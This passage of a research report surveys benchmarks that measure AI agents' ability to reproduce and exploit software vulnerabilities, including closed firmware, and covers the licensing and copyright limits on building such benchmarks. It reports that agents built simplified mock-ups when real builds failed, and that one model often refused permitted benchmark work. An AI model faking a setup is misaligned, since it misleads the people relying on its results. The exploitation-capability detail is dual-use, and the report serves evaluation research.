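Open tasks also let other researchers check and reuse the work. Roh and colleagues ran newer models on the CVE-Bench tasks with the original oracle, and their scores are comparable with the old ones. Being able to do this justifies some loss of realism, if people describe the result as a score on open-source software. Zhu and colleagues call CVE-Bench a real-world benchmark, which is accurate about the individual flaws but could easily mislead readers about the range of targets.

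### Automated pipelines

Automation might remove the manual work of reproducing CVEs, but that work is not the main obstacle. Ullah and colleagues built CVE-GENIE, a system of AI agents that takes a CVE number, downloads the vulnerable source code, sets up the program, and writes an exploit and a script to check it. They ran it on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, and it reproduced 428 (51%), in 22 programming languages, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE.

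CVE-GENIE finds the source code through GitHub links in the CVE record. For closed-source software, the user can supply a repository address instead, but this only helps someone who already has the code, usually the vendor. Pipelines like this make class A much easier to cover but do very little for the other three classes.

The failures are informative too. In a trial with 60 CVEs, the best of the models that Ullah and colleagues tested for the setup job succeeded with 32. The models repeatedly made three mistakes:

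- When a program would not build, they made a simplified mock-up of it.
- They installed the latest version of a package instead of the vulnerable one.
- They assumed that a server was running without checking.

He et al. saw the same mock-up problem with firmware in ReproBench. In CVE-GENIE, it persisted even after five rounds of criticism from a second model. Some setups also needed external hardware that the agents did not have, and many projects had inaccurate or incomplete installation instructions.

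Other pipelines had related difficulties. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025), 20 of the 71 CVEs the system reproduced needed more than one container, and outdated or broken documentation links made it hard to choose the right versions. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) reports that three agents tested on 80 web flaws handled simple libraries well but consistently failed with services that combined several components and a login.

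*Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025) covers general software, not CVEs in particular. Its most common failure was in building the container, at 36% on average, and stronger models hardly reduced it. A commercial business suite usually has several services, a database and user accounts, so its builds would probably fail more often, even if researchers had the software and permission to use it.

### Faulty reproductions of open-source flaws

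Open-source software makes a reproduction easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the reproduction is correct. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, collected 104 papers on AI-driven vulnerability work and found that 59 still had publicly available code or data. Chen tried to run the material from 18 papers. Ten worked as supplied, and one worked after a small repair to its environment. The others failed mostly because the list of required packages was missing or unusable, or because they needed outside services or datasets.

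Chen also ran the 102 cases published with *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*. In 58 of them, the CVE number inside the script differed from the number on the folder, and some scripts tested a different flaw from the one they were supposed to reproduce.

Chen repeated the tests for 30 cases that appeared to succeed, this time on versions of the software with the flaw fixed, and 20 still reported success. In one OpenSSL case, the script called a function with an empty value, which crashes any version of the library, with or without the flaw. In another check, 7 of 19 tests reported success on harmless input.

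The study is a single-author preprint, and Chen describes its results as exploratory. The case-level figures come almost entirely from one automated pipeline, so they are a poor estimate of the error rate in hand-checked benchmarks. CyberGym and SEC-bench already require the trigger to stop working on the fixed version, which would have caught the OpenSSL mistake. A laboratory would need the exact vulnerable and fixed versions of a firewall's software to apply the same check.

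Containers that once worked can also break. Chen traced several failures to old base images whose package sources had moved or shut down, and could fix some by changing a few lines. When Roh and colleagues ran an AI attack framework on CVE-Bench, the PrestaShop task never started.

### Current scores

Scores on CVE-Bench have risen a lot since its publication. Given five attempts, agents based on GPT-4o exploited up to 13% of the flaws without a description of the flaw and 25% with one. Roh and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of the 40 undefended targets (65%) without a description, in one attempt each. ARTEX, an attack framework that espionage and criminal groups have used, compromised 20 of the targets with a DeepSeek model.

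Some of these successes may not involve the flaw named in the task, because the oracle accepts any attack that produces one of its eight outcomes. The flaws have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of them. Even so, CVE-Bench now does little to distinguish the strongest models.

The original CyberGym and SEC-bench papers are now poor guides to current performance. The best CyberGym score in its paper was 22%, by GPT-5, and the best SEC-bench scores were 18% for triggering flaws and 34% for fixing them. By May 2026, Wang and colleagues had reported in the ExploitGym paper that frontier models performed strongly on many existing security benchmarks, including CyberGym. That statement does not mean that the best models solve nearly everything in any particular benchmark.

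Models succeeded much less often on ExploitGym in the same month. With two hours per task and standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of the 898 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 did so in 120 (13%). With the defences on, Mythos Preview still completed 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 completed 21 of its 120. In a separate experiment with a six-hour limit and the defences off, Mythos Preview reached 204 successes, and its total was still rising.

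The highest possible score on ExploitGym is unknown because Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. All their experiments together solved 239 tasks, or 27%. The benchmark could therefore saturate well below 100%, and a score of 17% may indicate more skill than it seems to.

In the May 2026 *ExploitBench* results, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 18 cases. Publicly available models could not reliably get past V8's internal sandbox, even though the flaws were already known and the models had the patches.

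## Licences, contracts and access to old versions

If Zhu and colleagues dropped their open-source rule and tried to add a Fortinet firewall to CVE-Bench, they would have to obtain the product, find the vulnerable release, activate it, study it, publish the scores and give other researchers the same target. Contracts or copyright law affect every step, and giving others the same target is the hardest.

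### Getting the product

A customer who buys a firewall owns the box but has only a licence for the software inside it. Fortinet (2026) limits that licence to the customer's "internal business purposes" unless Fortinet agrees otherwise in writing, and customers accept the terms by installing or using the product. Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025) also limits customers to internal use, however they acquired the software.

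An AI developer could reasonably call testing its own models before release an internal purpose, but a public benchmark would be harder to describe that way.

Written permission would settle the question, but only if it comes from someone who can bind the company. At Fortinet, only the senior vice-president for legal matters or someone more senior can do so. Fortinet warns customers in its agreement not to rely on statements by sales staff and sales engineers, so an email from one of them offers little protection.

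A laboratory that buys a second-hand device to get its old firmware may be unable to download another version if the wrong one is installed. Fortinet may refuse to register a product that the customer didn't buy from Fortinet itself or an authorised reseller, and Palo Alto Networks requires people who buy from unauthorised sellers to go through a licence transfer procedure. The laboratory may not need the vendor's help if the device arrives with exactly the right version.

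### Getting the vulnerable version

In a guide for one of its network devices, Fortinet (2022) lists firmware upgrades among the benefits of registration. It also sells support services for registered units under terms separate from the software licence. A researcher without a registered device therefore can't assume access to the current firmware, let alone older versions.

Even paying Fortinet customers have no right to demand a particular release, because the licence covers updates that the company provides "at its option". Fortinet also withdraws its warranty from products that the customer has not updated to the latest version. This term is sensible for a company that wants to protect its network, but a benchmark author needs to leave the flaw in place.

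Vendors may also remove a vulnerable release from their download sites because a customer might install it by mistake. A researcher then has to find somebody who already has a copy and is allowed to use it for the test.

A laboratory can reduce this problem by saving releases before anyone knows they are vulnerable. Palo Alto Networks allows "a reasonable number of archival or backup copies". A laboratory that licensed six popular gateways and saved every release would often have the vulnerable version when a flaw became public. But it couldn't pass the file to another laboratory, and Fortinet customers have to destroy or return their copies if Fortinet terminates the agreement.

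Old open-source releases can also be missing, as with CouchDB, but researchers can search public archives for a substitute. A closed product may have no public archive.

### Activation and trial periods

Having the file may not be enough to run the whole product. Palo Alto Networks may require an authorisation code to activate subscriptions, which include its cloud security services. It issues these codes when it fulfils an order. If a flaw is in a component that works only with a subscription, a firewall without that subscription cannot serve as a target.

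Online activation is also a problem because researchers should cut the target off from the internet to stop a model from attacking outsiders, and the product then can't contact its vendor to activate. Restoring the target to a saved state after each attempt may also undo the activation. The simplest solution is a licence designed for isolated networks, if the vendor offers one.

Free trials look like a cheap way to get a target. Palo Alto Networks lets customers evaluate a product for 30 days, though it can end the trial early or agree to extend it. Thirty days is long enough for one round of testing, even with a week or two of preparation. The CVE-Bench experiment used 30 attempts per task, which would take 60 hours on a single copy at ExploitGym's two-hour limit.

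The CVE-Bench containers don't expire, so a laboratory can reuse them whenever a new AI model appears. If it instead tested a new model every two months for two years on a firewall with a trial licence, it would need 12 trials. The vendor could refuse any of them or supply a release that already fixes the vulnerability.

A paid licence avoids the deadline, but running many tests at once may still be expensive. Palo Alto Networks ties some software licences to a specific physical or virtual device, so a researcher who can start 20 copies of WordPress for free may need 20 licences to do the same with a firewall. Fortinet forbids customers to use its software on a device they don't own and control. Read literally, this would rule out a rented cloud server, but the same agreement covers Fortinet's cloud software, so a laboratory would need to ask Fortinet how the rule applies.

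The Palo Alto Networks terms also bar customers from using lab or not-for-resale editions on a live business network. A lab edition is probably the best starting point for a benchmark, but the restrictions on analysis, publication and sharing still apply.

### Contract limits on analysis

To write a reference exploit and an oracle for a closed product, a researcher often has to reverse engineer it, which means working out how it functions without the vendor's source code. A common method is decompilation, which turns machine code back into something like source code. Fortinet customers may not "reverse engineer, decompile, decrypt, disassemble" the software. The ban on decryption matters because some vendors encrypt their firmware.

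Palo Alto Networks also bans reverse engineering and decompilation, except where local law expressly permits them. The same research could therefore comply with the contract in one country and breach it in another.

If a university tests a commercial AI model on the servers of the model's developer, any firmware code the model reads goes to that developer. Fortinet forbids customers to share "non-public features or content" with third parties, so this could be a breach even if the university never publishes anything. An AI company that tests its own model on its own machines doesn't have this problem.

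The penalties for a breach are serious enough to worry a university's lawyers. Fortinet can terminate its agreement immediately. Palo Alto Networks gives customers 30 days to correct a breach that can be corrected. Its agreement normally limits each side's liability for direct damages to the greater of $1 million or the product's price, but this limit doesn't apply to breaches of the use restrictions.

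### The US rule on access controls

Copyright protects firmware as a computer program, so anyone who copies or distributes it generally needs permission or a legal exception. A contract binds only the people who accept it.

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Encryption on a firmware image can be such a measure. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights.

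The latest set appeared in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) and took effect on 28 October 2024, according to the law firm Finnegan. It includes an exemption for good-faith security research. The regulation, as published by the U.S. Copyright Office, sets these conditions:

- The researcher works on a lawfully acquired device on which the program runs, or on a computer or network with its owner's or operator's authorisation.
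- The sole purpose is good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw.
- The researcher works in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public.
- The researcher uses the resulting information primarily to improve the security of that class of device or its users.
- The researcher doesn't use or keep the information in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

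A laboratory that buys a firewall and decrypts its firmware to reproduce a known flaw on an isolated network has a good case under these conditions. A company that wanted the results mainly to advertise its model's hacking skill would have more trouble meeting the fourth condition. Anyone who posted the decrypted firmware online would probably not meet the fifth.

The exemption applies only to the ban on circumvention. It doesn't cancel a contract or give protection under other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Section 1201 also separately bans supplying circumvention tools, and these exemptions don't lift that ban. A researcher who is allowed to decrypt an image privately might still be barred from including the decryption tool in a benchmark.

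The current security exemption runs until October 2027. Blaze and Bellovin have asked the Copyright Office to renew it in their *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The security exemption will therefore probably continue until October 2030, but the final decision is still to come.

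Researchers also need a legal basis for any copies they make. US law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Naked Security reports that in an earlier rulemaking, the Acting Register found that good-faith security research on a wider range of devices was likely to be fair use. That finding helps a laboratory that makes working copies for its own study, but it is much weaker support for publishing a complete firewall image that other people could run instead of buying the product.

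### The EU Software Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), usually called the Software Directive, gives users some rights that a contract cannot remove. It voids contract terms that conflict with Article 6 or with paragraphs 2 and 3 of Article 5. The table shows what these provisions allow.

| Provision | What a lawful user may do | Main limit | Can a contract restrict it? |
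|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1) | Copy or alter the program for its intended use, including to correct errors | Only as far as necessary | Yes, but it cannot rule out error correction entirely |
| Article 5(2) | Make a back-up copy | Only if necessary for using the program | No |
| Article 5(3) | Observe, study or test how the program works, to learn the ideas and principles behind it | Only while loading, running or storing it as the user is entitled to | No |
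| Article 6 | Decompile code to make an independently created program work with it | Only the necessary parts, and the user may not use the information for other goals | No |

Article 5(3) is the most useful provision for a benchmark. A model that attacks a firewall from outside tests the firewall's behaviour without decompiling anything. A European laboratory with a valid licence could argue that a contract can't forbid such testing. A vendor could reply that Article 5(3) covers only tests meant to reveal the ideas and principles behind the program, whereas the laboratory wants to learn about the AI model. I don't expect Article 5(3) to help with distribution, because it does not address giving copies to others.

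 The European Court has dealt more directly with decompilation, in a dispute about Article 5(1).

In *Top System v Belgium* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, without also meeting the conditions in Article 6. SELOR, the Belgian government's recruitment office, had decompiled part of a program by its supplier, Top System, to disable a function that didn't work properly. The case concerned the 1991 version of the directive, but SCL's *Court of Justice rules that software buyers can decompile programs* (2021) explains that the relevant provisions of the current version are the same in substance.

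Under the ruling, decompilation isn't necessary if the purchaser can lawfully get the source code. The contract may regulate corrections, for example by making the vendor responsible for them. The purchaser can't use the decompiled code for any purpose other than correction, or distribute it without the vendor's consent.

*Top System* is weak support for decompiling a program to build a benchmark. A security flaw could count as an error, which the court defined as a defect that causes a malfunction and affects the program's intended use. But the ruling covers decompiling to correct errors, and a benchmark author wants to keep the flaw and exploit it. The vendor has usually also released a fix for a known vulnerability, which makes it hard to argue that the customer has to decompile the program to correct the flaw.

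### Publishing the results

A laboratory that has tested a model lawfully may still be unable to publish the score. Fortinet customers may not "disclose the results of any benchmarking or performance measurements". Palo Alto Networks forbids its customers to publish "any benchmark, performance or comparison tests" that they run on its products. The *End User License Agreement* (2026) of Trellix, another security company, has a similar ban that also covers "analysis relating to the Software", but it allows publication with prior written permission.

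Whether these terms cover AI benchmarks is debatable. Vendors presumably had speed tests and product comparisons in mind, and an exploitation benchmark measures the model, not the firewall. However, readers also learn something about the firewall from a result such as "the model broke into this firewall in four of five attempts". The Palo Alto Networks wording covers tests run "on the Products", which describes such an experiment fairly well. The Fortinet clause restricts only disclosure, so it does not prohibit private tests.

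Palo Alto Networks has threatened to enforce its clause. Vumetric's *Palo Alto Networks threatens to sue security startup for comparison review* (2020) describes the company's cease-and-desist letter to Orca Security, which had posted videos comparing a Palo Alto Networks product with its own. Orca considered itself a competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Palo Alto Networks would treat a university. Still, benchmark authors can't assume the clause will go unenforced.

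Testers have published results for named firewalls. SecureIQLab's *Command &amp; Control Prevention Comparative Report* (2023) covers six firewalls from four vendors. The testers measured how often each blocked traffic from Cobalt Strike, a tool for simulating attacks, in six scenarios. The two Palo Alto Networks products blocked 99.1%, the two Fortinet products 20.0%, the Check Point product 18.9% and the Cisco product 13.3%. Palo Alto Networks had little reason to object to these results. It is unclear whether the other vendors agreed to publication, so the report does not show that testers can safely publish without permission.

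A laboratory could reduce the risk by publishing only a total, such as 6 successes on 20 proprietary products, but readers then couldn't tell whether the model had broken into firewalls or only into business software.

### Sharing the environment

The right to use one copy is enough for private testing but not for a public benchmark that gives copies to strangers. Neither the US exemption nor the EU provisions described above grant the right to distribute copies. Fortinet forbids customers to distribute its software, and Palo Alto Networks allows transfers only in limited circumstances.

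Both vendors also forbid customers to give third parties access to the software, so hosting it on one server for other researchers to use doesn't solve the problem. Palo Alto Networks makes an exception for contractors who provide IT services solely for the customer's benefit, but outside researchers testing their own models hardly fit that description.

Second-hand sales may be easier in the EU. Once a vendor has sold a copy of a program there, it can't use its distribution right to stop the resale of that copy. Vendors may argue that they never sold the software, and an older Fortinet licence describes the software as "licensed, not sold". Even if the laboratory won that argument, it could pass on one used firewall but not make 50 copies of the firmware.

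Firmware usually also contains open-source components, which are easier to share. Fortinet accepts that open-source licences take precedence over its own terms where they give broader rights. For components under the GNU General Public License, it offers the source code, including its own modifications, for $25. If the flaw is in one of these components, a benchmark author may be able to publish that component as an ordinary container task, but can't do the same for a flaw in Fortinet's own login page.

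### Publishing a recipe without the image

The usual workaround is to publish everything except the vendor's software, as vrnetlab does for routers. A benchmark author could do the same with a firewall, publishing the configuration, the reset script, the oracle and the exact version number. People who compile firmware collections can publish the vendors' download links instead of the files.

A good recipe should also include a cryptographic hash of the image, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file changes. Two laboratories whose files have the same hash can be confident they have the same software. Without this check, one laboratory might test a release with the flaw while another tests a repaired build with a similar name and mistakes an impossible task for a failure by the model.

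Sharing a recipe avoids distributing the vendor's image, but every user still needs a lawful copy and must follow the licence. The recipe also can't contain parts of the vendor's code. If the setup depends on a modified system file, the author may have to describe the change instead of supplying the file, and users may then make the change incorrectly.

The larger problem comes later, when images disappear. Suppose a model succeeds on 10 of a benchmark's 20 proprietary targets, scoring 50%. A second laboratory that can obtain only 14 of the images could measure anything from 29% to 71% for the same model, even if it behaves the same way on every target. The score would be 4 out of 14 if the model had succeeded on all six missing targets, and 10 out of 14 if it had failed on all six.

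Missing images probably skew the tasks that outsiders can still run toward recent flaws and vendors with open download pages. Older releases have had more time to disappear, and products that require a support contract are harder to get. Some of the firmware addresses in ReproBench were also blocked in certain regions.

Researchers can correct for this by comparing models only on the targets that both laboratories have. The first laboratory must then publish a separate result for each target, but the vendors' publication clauses may forbid publishing results for named products. An author who plans to distribute a recipe should therefore ask for permission to publish results by product at the start, while it is still possible to leave out a vendor that refuses.

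Libraries could preserve some old versions. A U.S. Copyright Office exemption lets eligible libraries, archives and museums circumvent access controls to preserve lawfully acquired software that is no longer reasonably available commercially. Outside its building, a library can give only one user at a time access to each copy it owns, for a limited period, and only if it has no notice that the user has any purpose other than private study, scholarship or research. A university group might qualify, but a company testing a commercial model would have a weaker case. An old firmware release also may not count as unavailable while the vendor still sells the same firewall with newer firmware.

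## Working without source code

A laboratory that has licensed a firewall, saved the vulnerable release and received permission to publish its results still has only machine code for most of the product. It can run that code, but it can't recompile the program with extra checks, the way CyberGym does with open-source software. An AI agent attacking the firewall must also work out what the program does from the machine code.

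The problem affects a large share of the flaws attackers exploit. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46.5% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue come from vendors that don't release source code. The figure is rough because flaws are classified by vendor, not by product, and some vendors release the source code for only some of their products.

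### What a benchmark author loses

With source code, a benchmark author can compile a program before and after a fix, using the same compiler and settings. Any differences between the two binaries then come from known changes in the source. In *CYBERBINGYM*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prepared 100 such pairs from open-source projects. The median pair differs by about 1,000 lines of source and the largest by more than a million, but a person can read those lines. A firewall vendor's update may mix the fix with new features, and the benchmark author has no source to help separate them.

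Losing the sanitizer matters because a program can misuse memory without crashing. If it reads a few bytes past the end of a buffer, it may get meaningless data and keep running, and an oracle that detects only crashes will miss the flaw.

Some tools can check memory use in a finished binary. Windows includes one called Driver Verifier, which can place a driver's blocks of memory next to inaccessible areas so that an overrun causes an immediate crash. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, replayed 262 valid crash reports with and without Driver Verifier. Five caused a crash only with it on, and 19 only with it off, because the tool also changes timing and memory layout. An author using such a tool should test with it on and off. Customers often can't install one on an appliance.

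The benchmark author also needs to know where the flaw is, to check that an agent found the intended flaw and not another. For an open-source project, the public fix usually shows the location. For a closed product, the author may have to compare the binaries from before and after an update, a method known as patch diffing.

Kim and colleagues built WinDiffer, a patch-diffing system for Windows. It matches the functions in two versions of a program and lists those that changed. A language model selects the changes that look relevant to security, and an AI agent traces each one to the flaw it fixes and writes a report. Kim and colleagues checked the reports by hand and produced a list of 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed between January and September 2026. It takes a lot of work to recover information that an open-source project publishes, but the list shows that ground truth for proprietary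 software is obtainable.

Hints are also harder to remove without source code. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt their programs without function names, debugging information or sanitizer messages, any of which might have pointed to the flaw. In an early version of the benchmark by Spence and colleagues, an internal name remained in the binary as readable text, and an agent found the answer by searching for that name. The researchers removed the text and rebuilt the program, but a benchmark author can't do the same with a vendor's firewall. If the firewall's login page displays a version number, a model may recall the public advisory for that version, and changing the page means modifying the vendor's software.

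### What the agent loses

Compilation discards most of what makes a program readable, including comments, variable names, data types and much of the structure. A decompiler turns the compiled program back into source code, but *VulDec* (Grasso, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) explains that it can't recover the original exactly because the discarded information is gone. Traditional decompilers produce long, approximate code that stays close to the machine instructions.

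For example, a programmer might write `if (length > packet->limit)`. A decompiler might show the same check as `if (*(int *)(param_1 + 0x18) < param_2)`. The logic is intact, but a reader has to work out that `param_1` is a packet and that the number 24 bytes into it is a size limit, and a large program contains thousands of such lines.

The quality of decompiled code depends on the tool. Kim and colleagues compared three decompilers on 3,873 Windows functions and counted how often each one named the field that a program was reading or writing at a fixed position in memory. Ghidra, which is free, named the field in 2% of these accesses, Binary Ninja in 9% and IDA Pro in 14%. These rates are low given that Microsoft publishes symbols for Windows, which are the names of functions and other items that a compiler can store with a program.

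Language models can also decompile code. Grasso and colleagues trained models on pairs of source and machine code, and the output had an edit similarity of about 56% to the original source, where 100% would mean identical text. They then trained other models to spot vulnerable functions in decompiled code. These models reached a macro F1-score of 0.61 on a test set in which 3% of the functions were vulnerable. That result is modest because macro F1 averages the scores for each category, so in a two-way choice, a detector that labeled every function safe would already score about 0.49.

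Some vendors also encrypt their firmware images, which a decompiler cannot read until they are decrypted. A benchmark that supplies only the encrypted image tests both decryption and code analysis, so an agent could fail because it never saw the code. Supplying the decrypted code separates the two skills but brings back the licence problems.

### Open-source programs with the source removed

Wijayadi and colleagues avoid the licence problems by using open-source programs and hiding the source. Their benchmark, CyberBinGym, builds on CyberGym tasks and the OSS-Fuzz archive behind them. They rebuilt the programs, got 604 working pairs, and chose 100 tasks from these, covering 53 projects. The programs process images and documents, compress files, encrypt data or handle network traffic. All the flaws are memory errors.

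The agent gets the vulnerable and the fixed binary, with no description of the flaw, and a set of analysis tools. It can also reach a victim service, which is a separate container running the vulnerable program. The researchers switched off web search and limited other internet access. Each attempt has two scores:

- For recovery, the agent must submit an input that sets off the sanitizer in a hidden copy of the vulnerable program and causes no failure in the fixed one.
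- For exploitation, the agent must retrieve a secret from the victim service. Someone then reads the log of the attempt and rejects the result if the agent attacked the test environment or used a command feature that the program already had.

Hiding a second, instrumented copy of each program solves the oracle problem well, but it requires the source code.

| Agent | Flaws recovered | Programs exploited | Average cost per task |
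|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 | $28.11 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 of 100 | 6 of 100 | $14.90 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 of 100 | 0 of 100 | $38.34 |

The researchers ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, under special access programmes. All three agents can find a flaw from a binary patch. Gaining control of the program is much harder, and most attempts stopped at a crash.

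The 20% exploitation score partly measures discovery, because Codex didn't always exploit the flaw that the task was about. In four of its 20 successes, it judged the patched flaw too weak and found a different one in the old version. Those flaws still put anyone running the old version at risk.

The result also depends heavily on how the researchers compiled the programs. They took the 20 programs that Codex had exploited and rebuilt them with standard protections, such as randomised memory addresses and checks that stop a program after certain memory overwrites. Codex then exploited only two of them, though it still recovered 15 of the flaws. Variation between attempts and technical failures caused some of the drop, but probably not most of it. A benchmark meant to represent a particular firewall would need the same protections as that firewall.

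Wijayadi and colleagues measured the value of patch diffing by giving Codex 20 tasks with and without the fixed binary. With the fixed binary, Codex recovered 18 flaws instead of 11 and exploited five programs instead of two. The improvement in recovery is fairly convincing, but the three extra exploits could easily be luck. Trying again helped about as much as having the patch. When the researchers made three attempts at each of 20 tasks, Codex exploited 11.7% in an average attempt and 25% in at least one of the three.

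The logs give better evidence that the patch was useful. In 17 of the 26 successful attempts by Codex and Claude Code, a difference between the two binaries pointed directly to the flaw that the agent exploited. GPT-5.6 classified the attempts, which is a weakness, although it had to cite supporting steps from each log.

Patch diffing is a realistic skill to test for appliances, since vendors also ship their fixes as binaries. However, the attacker needs both the vulnerable and patched releases, and vendors often limit downloads to customers.

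### Private programs written for a benchmark

Spence and colleagues were more worried about familiarity, because a model that recognises a well-known program can skip much of the work of understanding it, even with all the names removed. For their benchmark, SRE-Bench, they wrote 19 programs from scratch and kept them private. This took more than 5,000 hours of expert time, or about 260 hours per program, including the graders and the software that protects the binaries. That is more than ten times as long as any CVE-Bench task took.

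The programs average about 17,000 lines of code. Compiling them with different settings and protections produced 262 binaries, each with six tasks. The agent has to prove that it understands a binary by doing something with it:

- communicate with a server that uses an undocumented network protocol;
- trigger hidden behaviour in a game;
- write a program that unpacks an unknown file format;
- clean up after harmless imitation malware;
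- take control of a simulated device through its firmware.

Graders written for each program check the results automatically. Spence and colleagues left out exploit development to measure reverse engineering by itself.

Some models were tested as the public gets them, with limits on time and steps, and others were tested inside AI companies without safeguards or a budget limit. The table shows how often the best models completed all six tasks for a binary.

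| Model | Public version, share of graded binaries | Unrestricted, average single attempt | Unrestricted, at least one of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9% | – | – |

The public score for GPT-6 Astra covers only 181 of the 262 binaries, largely because the model often refused the task on safety grounds. If refusals and other ungraded attempts counted as failures, its score would be 57%. The two settings also used different agent software and budgets, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards.

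The strongest unrestricted models score close to the maximum on SRE-Bench. However, GPT-6 Astra produced both complete and incomplete solutions for 69 binaries, and a user without the private graders would still have to work out which of the four attempts was correct.

Three of the 19 programs are firmware for a fictional microcontroller, with most of the code encrypted. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 each took full control of the simulated device in every unrestricted attempt. This suggests that unfamiliar, encrypted firmware is not in itself beyond current models. But there were only six firmware binaries, and the device is far simpler than a corporate firewall, which has a complete operating system and many programs.

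Other protections sharply lowered most models' scores. With the compiler settings fixed, adding the researchers' anti-analysis software cut the public GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 tasks out of six to 2.50, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10. This kind of protection may therefore help a vendor a lot against one model but hardly at all against a newer one.

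Spence and colleagues don't release the binaries, because publishing them would expose future models to them. Instead, they run other people's agents on request. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks, so SRE-Bench has some of the drawbacks of a private firewall test, though no licence is involved.

### The Windows kernel

DeepBinary, the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, uses proprietary software that people run. Its 12 targets are parts of the Windows 11 kernel, including file-system drivers, the licensing driver and the network stack. The agent gets the name of a target and the Windows build, a decompiler and a kernel debugger, but no hint about where a flaw might be. It has to find as many flaws as it can within three million output tokens.

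Each attempt uses two virtual machines, one running the target and one running the debugger. For every flaw, the agent must submit a program that crashes the kernel and an explanation of the cause. Scoring has two stages:

1. The system runs the submitted program on four fresh pairs of virtual machines, with Driver Verifier on for two of them in most cases. At least one run must crash.
2. A language model compares the explanation with the crash records. It decides whether the report is valid, whether it duplicates an earlier report, and how serious the flaw is.

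The fresh machines solve the reset problem, and an agent can't get credit for a crash it only claims to have caused. The AI judge is easier to doubt, particularly because it is GPT-6 Sol, which also found the most flaws. When Kim and colleagues attached false explanations to 30 real crashes, the judge rejected all of them. It also recognised all 48 duplicate reports in a test based on ten known flaws. The researchers didn't test whether it wrongly merges different flaws that produce similar crashes. Human reviewers corrected 64 of the 1,226 verdicts, mostly on severity or duplicates.

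In the main comparison of seven models, GPT-6 Sol found 116 distinct flaws, Claude Opus 5 found 56 and Grok 4.7 found 25. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, found between 13 and 19 each. Together, the seven models found only 58 of the 228 flaws on the WinDiffer list.

Kim and colleagues report 146 previously unknown defects from their main comparison and a set of further experiments with GPT-6 Sol. They ran the agents on a Windows build from December 2025, then tried to reproduce the crashes on one from September 2026, counting a defect as a zero-day if it still crashed the newer build. This is good evidence that Microsoft hadn't fixed the defect, but it doesn't rule out that Microsoft or someone else already knew about it.

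Most of the 146 are also fairly minor. The judge classed 82 as causing only a crash and 43 as possibly leaking information. It classed the other 21 as memory corruption that might let an attacker run code or gain privileges, but no agent had to show this with a working exploit. In the main comparison, most findings in these two serious classes no longer crashed the September build, usually because Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

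The targets are also not much like the exposed side of a firewall. Three drivers that read disk images account for 186 of the 248 findings in the main comparison, and the three network targets account for only 21. The submitted programs run on the target machine under an ordinary user account, whereas someone attacking a VPN gateway from the internet starts without one.

### Three different measurements

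The scores from these benchmarks can't be averaged into a general score for binary-only hacking, because the agents had different tasks and different help.

| | CyberBinGym | SRE-Bench | DeepBinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Open source, rebuilt | Private, written for the benchmark | Proprietary, as shipped |
| Source probably in training data | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Symbols | Removed | Removed in many builds | Available |
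| Task | Find a patched flaw and exploit the program | Work out what the program does | Find flaws without a hint |
| Oracle | Sanitizer, then a secret | A grader for each program | Repeated crash, then an AI judge |
| Working exploit required | For the second score | No | No |

Familiarity with a program may help an agent a great deal. Spence and colleagues gave models a version of the compression program gzip with about 200 lines changed. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all eight builds at an average of about $2 each. On the researchers' own private compression program, it solved seven of eight at about $31 each. The private program also has a more complicated design, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Wijayadi and colleagues saw no sign in the logs they inspected that agents had memorised particular flaws in CyberBinGym, but an agent can benefit from knowing how Ghostscript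 or GnuPG works without remembering any of its bugs.

The evidence on how much symbols help is mixed. GPT-6 Sol found 44 flaws in DeepBinary without symbols, 37% fewer than its average of 70 with them. Kim and colleagues ran the test without symbols only once, and their 95% interval for the reduction runs from 4% to 54%. The whole drop came from file-system drivers. In SRE-Bench, removing symbols lowered the scores of the four weakest public models by 50% to 71% and those of three stronger ones by 10% to 15%, but it did not lower GPT-6 Astra's score. The kernel in DeepBinary is much larger than any SRE-Bench program, which may be why symbols still helped a strong model there.

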